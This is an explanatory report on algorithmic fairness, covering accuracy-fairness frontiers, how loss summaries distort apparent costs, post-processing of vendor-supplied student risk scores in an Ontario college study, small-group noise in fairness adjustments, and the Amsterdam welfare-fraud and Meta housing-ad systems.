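Wilms and Heitz compared their frontier with an earlier in-processing method on the Adult dataset. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 records and tried 100 thresholds per group on another 40,222. Their frontier was clearly better. Even at the most accurate point, where both groups have the same threshold, the earlier method did worse because its cut-off was gradual instead of sharp. That part of the gap was a shortcoming of the earlier method's model. But they chose the thresholds on the same records they used to measure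 the results, which makes their frontier look slightly too good.

The earlier method had no access to group membership, but it learned from the rest of each record to apply a lower cut-off to one group and a higher one to the other. Banning the use of group membership may therefore not prevent group-specific cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz's theory covers only one fairness score at a time, so it excludes equalised odds, which Wang and colleagues' method can handle.

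### When information creates the conflict

The economists Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Algorithm Design* how the frontier depends on the information an algorithm may use. They measure accuracy by each group's error rate and fairness by the gap between the two rates. A rule is on their frontier if no other rule improves one of these three figures without worsening another. By this measure, the lender with 200 applicants faces no trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because its most accurate rule misclassifies 20% of each group.

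The shape of the frontier depends on a property that Liang and colleagues call group-balance. Each group's best rule is the one that gives that group the fewest errors. The information is group-balanced if each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule. It is group-skewed if one group has the lower error rate even under the other group's best rule.

Suppose a blood test gives low, middle and high results, each to 30 of the 90 patients in group Red and 30 of the 90 in group Blue. In both groups, 10% of patients with a low result are ill and 90% of those with a high result are. A middle result means a 90% chance of illness in Red but only 10% in Blue. A doctor who does not know the patient's group must treat all middle results alike:

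| Rule for middle results | Errors in Red | Errors in Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 9 | 33 |
| Do not treat | 33 | 9 |
| Treat half at random | 21 | 21 |
| Treat Red only (requires knowing the group) | 9 | 9 |

This information is group-balanced. Without group membership, the doctor can make one group better off only by making the other worse off, but never has a reason to make both worse off. A doctor who can use group membership can make fewer errors than the lottery while keeping the two groups equal. Banning its use therefore harms accuracy, fairness or both, no matter which of the other rules the doctor would have chosen.

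Liang and colleagues consider a policymaker who can ban or blur the information an algorithm uses, while someone else chooses the most accurate rule. They prove that banning group membership is worse for every policymaker who values accuracy and fairness exactly when the remaining information is group-balanced. The theorem assumes that the person choosing the algorithm does better with each group's best rule than by deciding without any information.

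Group-skewed information creates a harsher conflict. In one example from Liang and colleagues, half of each group has the positive outcome. A test predicts the outcome perfectly in the Red group but is right only 60% of the time in the Blue group, so the error rates are 0% and 40%. Without the test, both are 50%. A policymaker who cares only about equality would ban the test, even though that would increase errors in both groups. In an experiment they cite, 31% of participants accepted a similar sacrifice, preferring a more equal division of money that left everyone worse off.

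If the algorithm may use group membership, the policymaker can do better by blurring Red's results until both groups have a 40% error rate. Blue's error rate cannot fall below 40% without a better test, so equality has to come entirely from worse decisions about Red. More generally, when group membership is allowed, banning any other input that affects decisions makes things worse for everyone who values accuracy and fairness. Liang and colleagues examined two health-care datasets and found one group-skewed and the other on the border between skewed and balanced.

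### How the summary changes the apparent loss

The same loss can look large or small depending on how a researcher reports it. Suppose the lender with 200 applicants earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 from each default. Its best rule approves 70 people, of whom 56 repay and 14 default, so its maximum profit is 42.

| Measure | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 5.6 points | 9 points |
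| Share of maximum profit lost | 27% | 43% |
| Accuracy lost per point closed of the criterion's own gap | 0.19 points | 0.30 points |
| Accuracy lost per point closed of the gap in approval rates | 0.30 points | 0.30 points |

Accuracy makes the loss look small because even a useless rule can score well. A lender that rejected everyone would be right 59% of the time. The best rule is only 21 points more accurate, and requiring demographic parity removes nine of those points. A loss looks even smaller in a small programme such as El Salvador's, where a one-point fall in precision lowers accuracy by less than 0.07 points.

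Measuring the loss as a share of profit avoids this problem, but the result depends on which costs the lender counts. If the lender deducts fixed costs of 20, demographic parity reduces profit from 22 to 4, a loss of 82%. Without that deduction, the same 18-unit loss is 43% of profit.

The accuracy lost per point of disparity depends on which disparity the researcher measures. For each point closed in the gap between the groups' approval rates, meeting either criterion loses the same accuracy, though equal opportunity closes only 18.75 of the 30 points. Equal opportunity seems more efficient than demographic parity when each is measured by its own gap.

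The soft-label method also finds 0.19 and 0.30 as its values of λ, because λ is the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed at a given point on the frontier. That rate is constant in the lender's case, but on most frontiers it rises as the gap closes. With the barycentre method for adjusting scores, closing the second half of the gap loses three times as much accuracy as closing the first. When the rate rises, a single average overstates the loss from a small adjustment and understates the loss from removing the last of the gap.

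### When the soft labels are biased

If the records are systematically wrong, more data make the estimated frontier more precise but do not bring it closer to the true one. In the earlier example, the lender's two groups were equally creditworthy, but the records listed seven of every 16 repayers in B as defaulters. Based on the estimated frontier, equal opportunity would lower accuracy by 2.5 points, when in reality it would raise accuracy by 15 points. The estimated gap in true positive rates for any two thresholds would still be correct, because the faulty records lower every probability in B by the same proportion, so a researcher who checked only the fairness estimates would find nothing wrong.

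Soft labels based on people's votes can hide bias in another way. Disagreement among voters shows how uncertain a case is when their mistakes are independent, but voters who share a prejudice agree, so the soft label is close to 0 or 1. The estimated frontier then shows high accuracy, but only at predicting the voters' opinions.

The division between limits in the data and shortcomings of the model has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest using their method to study measurement errors, but that requires some evidence of the true values. Without it, a model can match the estimated frontier and still lead to the wrong decisions. A perfect predictor of medical costs would be on the frontier for costs, but a hospital that used it to choose patients for extra care would still pass over sick Black patients.

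## Student warning scores bought from vendors: adjusting without access to the model

Cruz and Hardt could choose the best of a thousand models before adjusting its thresholds, but an organisation that buys a score must use the one it gets. Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students will finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact those at risk. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of opioid addiction treatment, recommends post-processing when the model is fixed, for example because a vendor supplies it. *Fairness Theatre* tests six such adjustments on the records of a public college in Ontario, Canada, and finds that most changed little or did harm.

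### What the college can see and change

The vendor decides what information the model uses, which outcome it predicts and which errors matter most. Contracts generally forbid the college from inspecting or retraining the model. But the college sees the scores, knows its students' groups and past results, and can change the cut-off.

The researchers had records of 168,550 students entering their first semester, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one and treated it as if they could not inspect it. They trained it on half the records, used a quarter to calibrate the scores and set up the adjustments, and measured the results on the remaining 42,138. They could not compare their replica with figures from the real system, so the results indicate only the rough size of the effects.

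A student counts as successful if they complete the programme within the time allowed. Transferring to another college counts as failure, just as dropping out does. The researchers compared students by age, gender and residency (domestic or international).

Before any adjustment, the model flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. The researchers consider flag rates of about 8–25% realistic given the time advisers have. Some of the gap comes from different base rates, since the published figures imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students did not finish. But the model's error rates also differed. It wrongly flagged 8% of successful domestic students and 2% of successful international students. Among students who did not finish, it missed 44% of domestic students and 56% of international students.

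### What the adjustments did

One adjustment adapts the bias scores of Chen and colleagues and reverses the decisions with the highest scores. The researchers looked for a rule that brought a chosen gap between groups below five percentage points and kept accuracy at 70% or more. If they found none, they allowed a gap of 10 points, then 15. For gender, the method cut the gap between women and men from 3.5 points to 0.3, measured by the share of successful students who were not flagged. To do this, it removed 4,842 flags, about 3,400 of them from students who did not finish. Among students who did not finish, the share not flagged rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

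The design of this version explains much of the harm. It estimated each student's gender from the score alone, although the college had gender on record. It therefore could not treat men and women with the same score differently. The accuracy floor was also too low to help. About 74% of students finished, so a model that flagged nobody would be 74% accurate and have no gap.

Another adjustment replaces predictions that seem biased. The college cannot run the vendor's model to see how a student's score would change if the student belonged to a different group, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the college's records and used that instead. They looked for students whose predicted chance of success depended most on their group. If such a student belonged to the smallest group, which the method assumes is the disadvantaged one, they replaced the student's prediction with the substitute's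 prediction for the same student as a member of the other group.

International students are the smaller group, but the model already flagged them less often. The method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap in flag rates from 16 points to 20. About 580 of the 706 predictions were for students who did not finish, and the change took them off the advisers' lists. When the researchers set the method to favour domestic students instead, it changed no predictions.

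A third adjustment sets a separate threshold for each group so that the model predicts success for about half of that group. This nearly equalised the flag rates, but it flagged more than half of all students and reduced accuracy by about 20 points.

The reject option method relabels students with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, removing flags in the group it favours and adding them in the others. It also favoured the smallest group by default, so it too widened the residency gap. The researchers then reran it to favour the group with the higher flag rate. The accuracy and flag totals in the table follow from the published rates for each group.

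| Adjustment | Groups | Gap in flag rates, before and after | Accuracy | Students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Domestic, international | 16 points | 84.0% | 18% |
| Bias scores | Women, men | 11 → 5 points | 79.3% | 6% |
| Substitute model | Domestic, international | 16 → 20 points | 82.9% | 16% |
| Common flag rate of about half | Domestic, international | 16 → 3 points | 64.3% | 54% |
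| Reject option, favouring the smaller group | Domestic, international | 16 → 21 points | 83.5% | 20% |
| Reject option, favouring the group flagged more | Domestic, international | 16 → 9 points | 83.6% | 17% |

The last row is much more encouraging than the rest. Its method amounts to a cut-off of 0.4 for domestic students and 0.6 for international students. It wrongly flags 5% of successful domestic students and 4% of successful international students. Among those who did not finish, it misses 50% of domestic students and 46% of international students. These rates are close to equalised odds. The method flags slightly fewer students than before and lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. The change still hurts some students, because it misses about 500 more domestic students who did not finish and finds only about 280 more international ones.

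The two remaining methods had very little effect. One applied a single new threshold to everyone, which cannot narrow a gap between groups by much. The other recalibrated each group's scores, but the scores were already well calibrated.

### Why extra flags do not help

Suppose a college has 15 advisers and 3,000 new students. The unadjusted model flags about 530 students, or 35 per adviser. With the common flag rate, it flags about 1,630, or more than 100 per adviser.

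If the advisers still have time for only 530 students, they must choose among those flagged. About 79% of the students on the original list would not finish, compared with 41% on the longer list. If the advisers chose at random from the longer list, they would reach about 220 students who need help instead of 420. If they began with the students at highest risk, they would in effect restore a single cut-off, and the flag rates would no longer be equal. As in the public programmes with fixed places, an adjustment is useful only if it fits the number of people the staff can help.

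However, this is an argument against the 50% target, which the researchers chose themselves, not against group-specific thresholds. Flagging 18% of the students in each group would have taken no more of the advisers' time than the original list.

The researchers use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the figures on a college's dashboard while the actual errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. They conclude that post-processing cannot make up for a buyer's lack of control over the model. They want contracts to give buyers information about the training data and inputs, regular audits, remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and the right to have the model retrained. They also want students to have a say in which fairness criterion the college uses. The researchers did not test these proposals, and they acknowledge that colleges have little bargaining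 power and that audit rights often achieve little.

Buyers may still be able to correct biased scores themselves. A college can compare each group's flags and errors before and after an adjustment without the vendor's help, and this check would have exposed the worst failures. The six methods did not include the standard one by Hardt and colleagues, and one of the six, the reject option, came close to equalised odds once it was set to favour the right group.

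### Why adjustments fail on new people

A threshold that equalises error rates among past students may not do so among future ones. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, tested three debiasing methods on nine tasks, including predictions of loan defaults, reoffending and school performance. They split each dataset into training and test records in 100 different ways. On nearly all the tasks, fairness in the test records varied widely and was often worse after debiasing than before. On four tasks, none of the methods achieved full equality.

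Noise is only part of the explanation. Six of the nine tasks, including those four, measured how reliable a selection or rejection was in each group. Equalised odds post-processing, one of the three methods, is not designed to equalise that reliability.

The noise comes mainly from small groups. Suppose that 80% of successful students in a large group avoid a flag, and the college wants the same rate in a small group. It has records of only 25 successful students from the small group, so it picks a cut-off that 20 of them pass. The gap in these records is zero. But the typical error in a percentage based on 25 people is

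√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08,

or eight percentage points, so 72% or 88% of future students might pass. If the gap was five points to begin with, the adjustment is about as likely to widen it as to narrow it. With 400 records the typical error is two points, and the adjustment would almost always help.

Agrawal and colleagues prove a general version of this. The variance that a fairness measure adds is inversely proportional to a group's share of the data, so the typical error is twice as large for a group a quarter as common. They also found that a partial adjustment gave fairer results on new data than a full one in 12 of 27 combinations of task and method. A partial adjustment leaves some of the real gap in place but copies less of the sample's error.

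Fairness measurements are unreliable for very small groups. The test records in *Fairness Theatre* include 42 students of unknown gender, only 18 of whom finished. The reject option raised the share of these 18 who avoided a flag from 67% to 72%, a difference of one student. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* checked small groups in the COMPAS and Adult data against a fixed ten-point limit. For one group, the check found a violation in only about half of 20 random splits of the data. The paper recommends a statistical test that accounts for group size.

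The size of the original gap matters too. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group-specific thresholds on data from lending, criminal justice, health care, education and other fields. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below five. The cases are few and not all independent, since two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. But noise would produce this pattern, because an error of a few points can exceed a small gap.

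In each of the five cases where a large gap did not narrow, it did narrow when Narla excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on records that were not used to train the model. A model usually predicts better on its training records than on new people, so thresholds set on those records may be wrong from the start. A college may not know which past students' records the vendor used for training, but it can avoid this problem by setting thresholds on students who enrolled after the vendor finished the model.

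### Two systems in use

Amsterdam corrected a welfare fraud model for bias, and the corrected model looked fair in testing but then failed on real applicants. The city retrained the model rather than post-processing its scores, but a post-processed score could fail in the same way if the applicants change. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 pieces of information to pick out applications for investigation. In early tests, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap almost disappeared.

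In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations also increased, although the city had wanted fewer. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the system.

The cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while staff had previously flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A low cut-off could explain the extra investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found no clear explanation for the reversed bias. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may have played a part.

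Meta's system for housing advertisements met its fairness target more successfully, but at a cost to advertisers. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts the bids it makes on advertisers' behalf so that the people who see an advertisement match the eligible audience by gender and estimated race. For example, if men are half of the eligible audience but receive only 40% of the views, the system has to shift 10% of all views from women to men.

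In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) also could not inspect the system, so they bought pairs of identical advertisements and ran one of each pair with the adjustment and one without. The adjustment brought the audience closer to the target, but the advertisement reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. Meta's figures under the settlement are based on views rather than people reached, so it can also improve them by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same users. The official reviewer checks totals that Meta supplies and receives no information about costs.

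Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost the advertiser less. At least part of the loss therefore came from how Meta chose to meet the target, not from the target itself.
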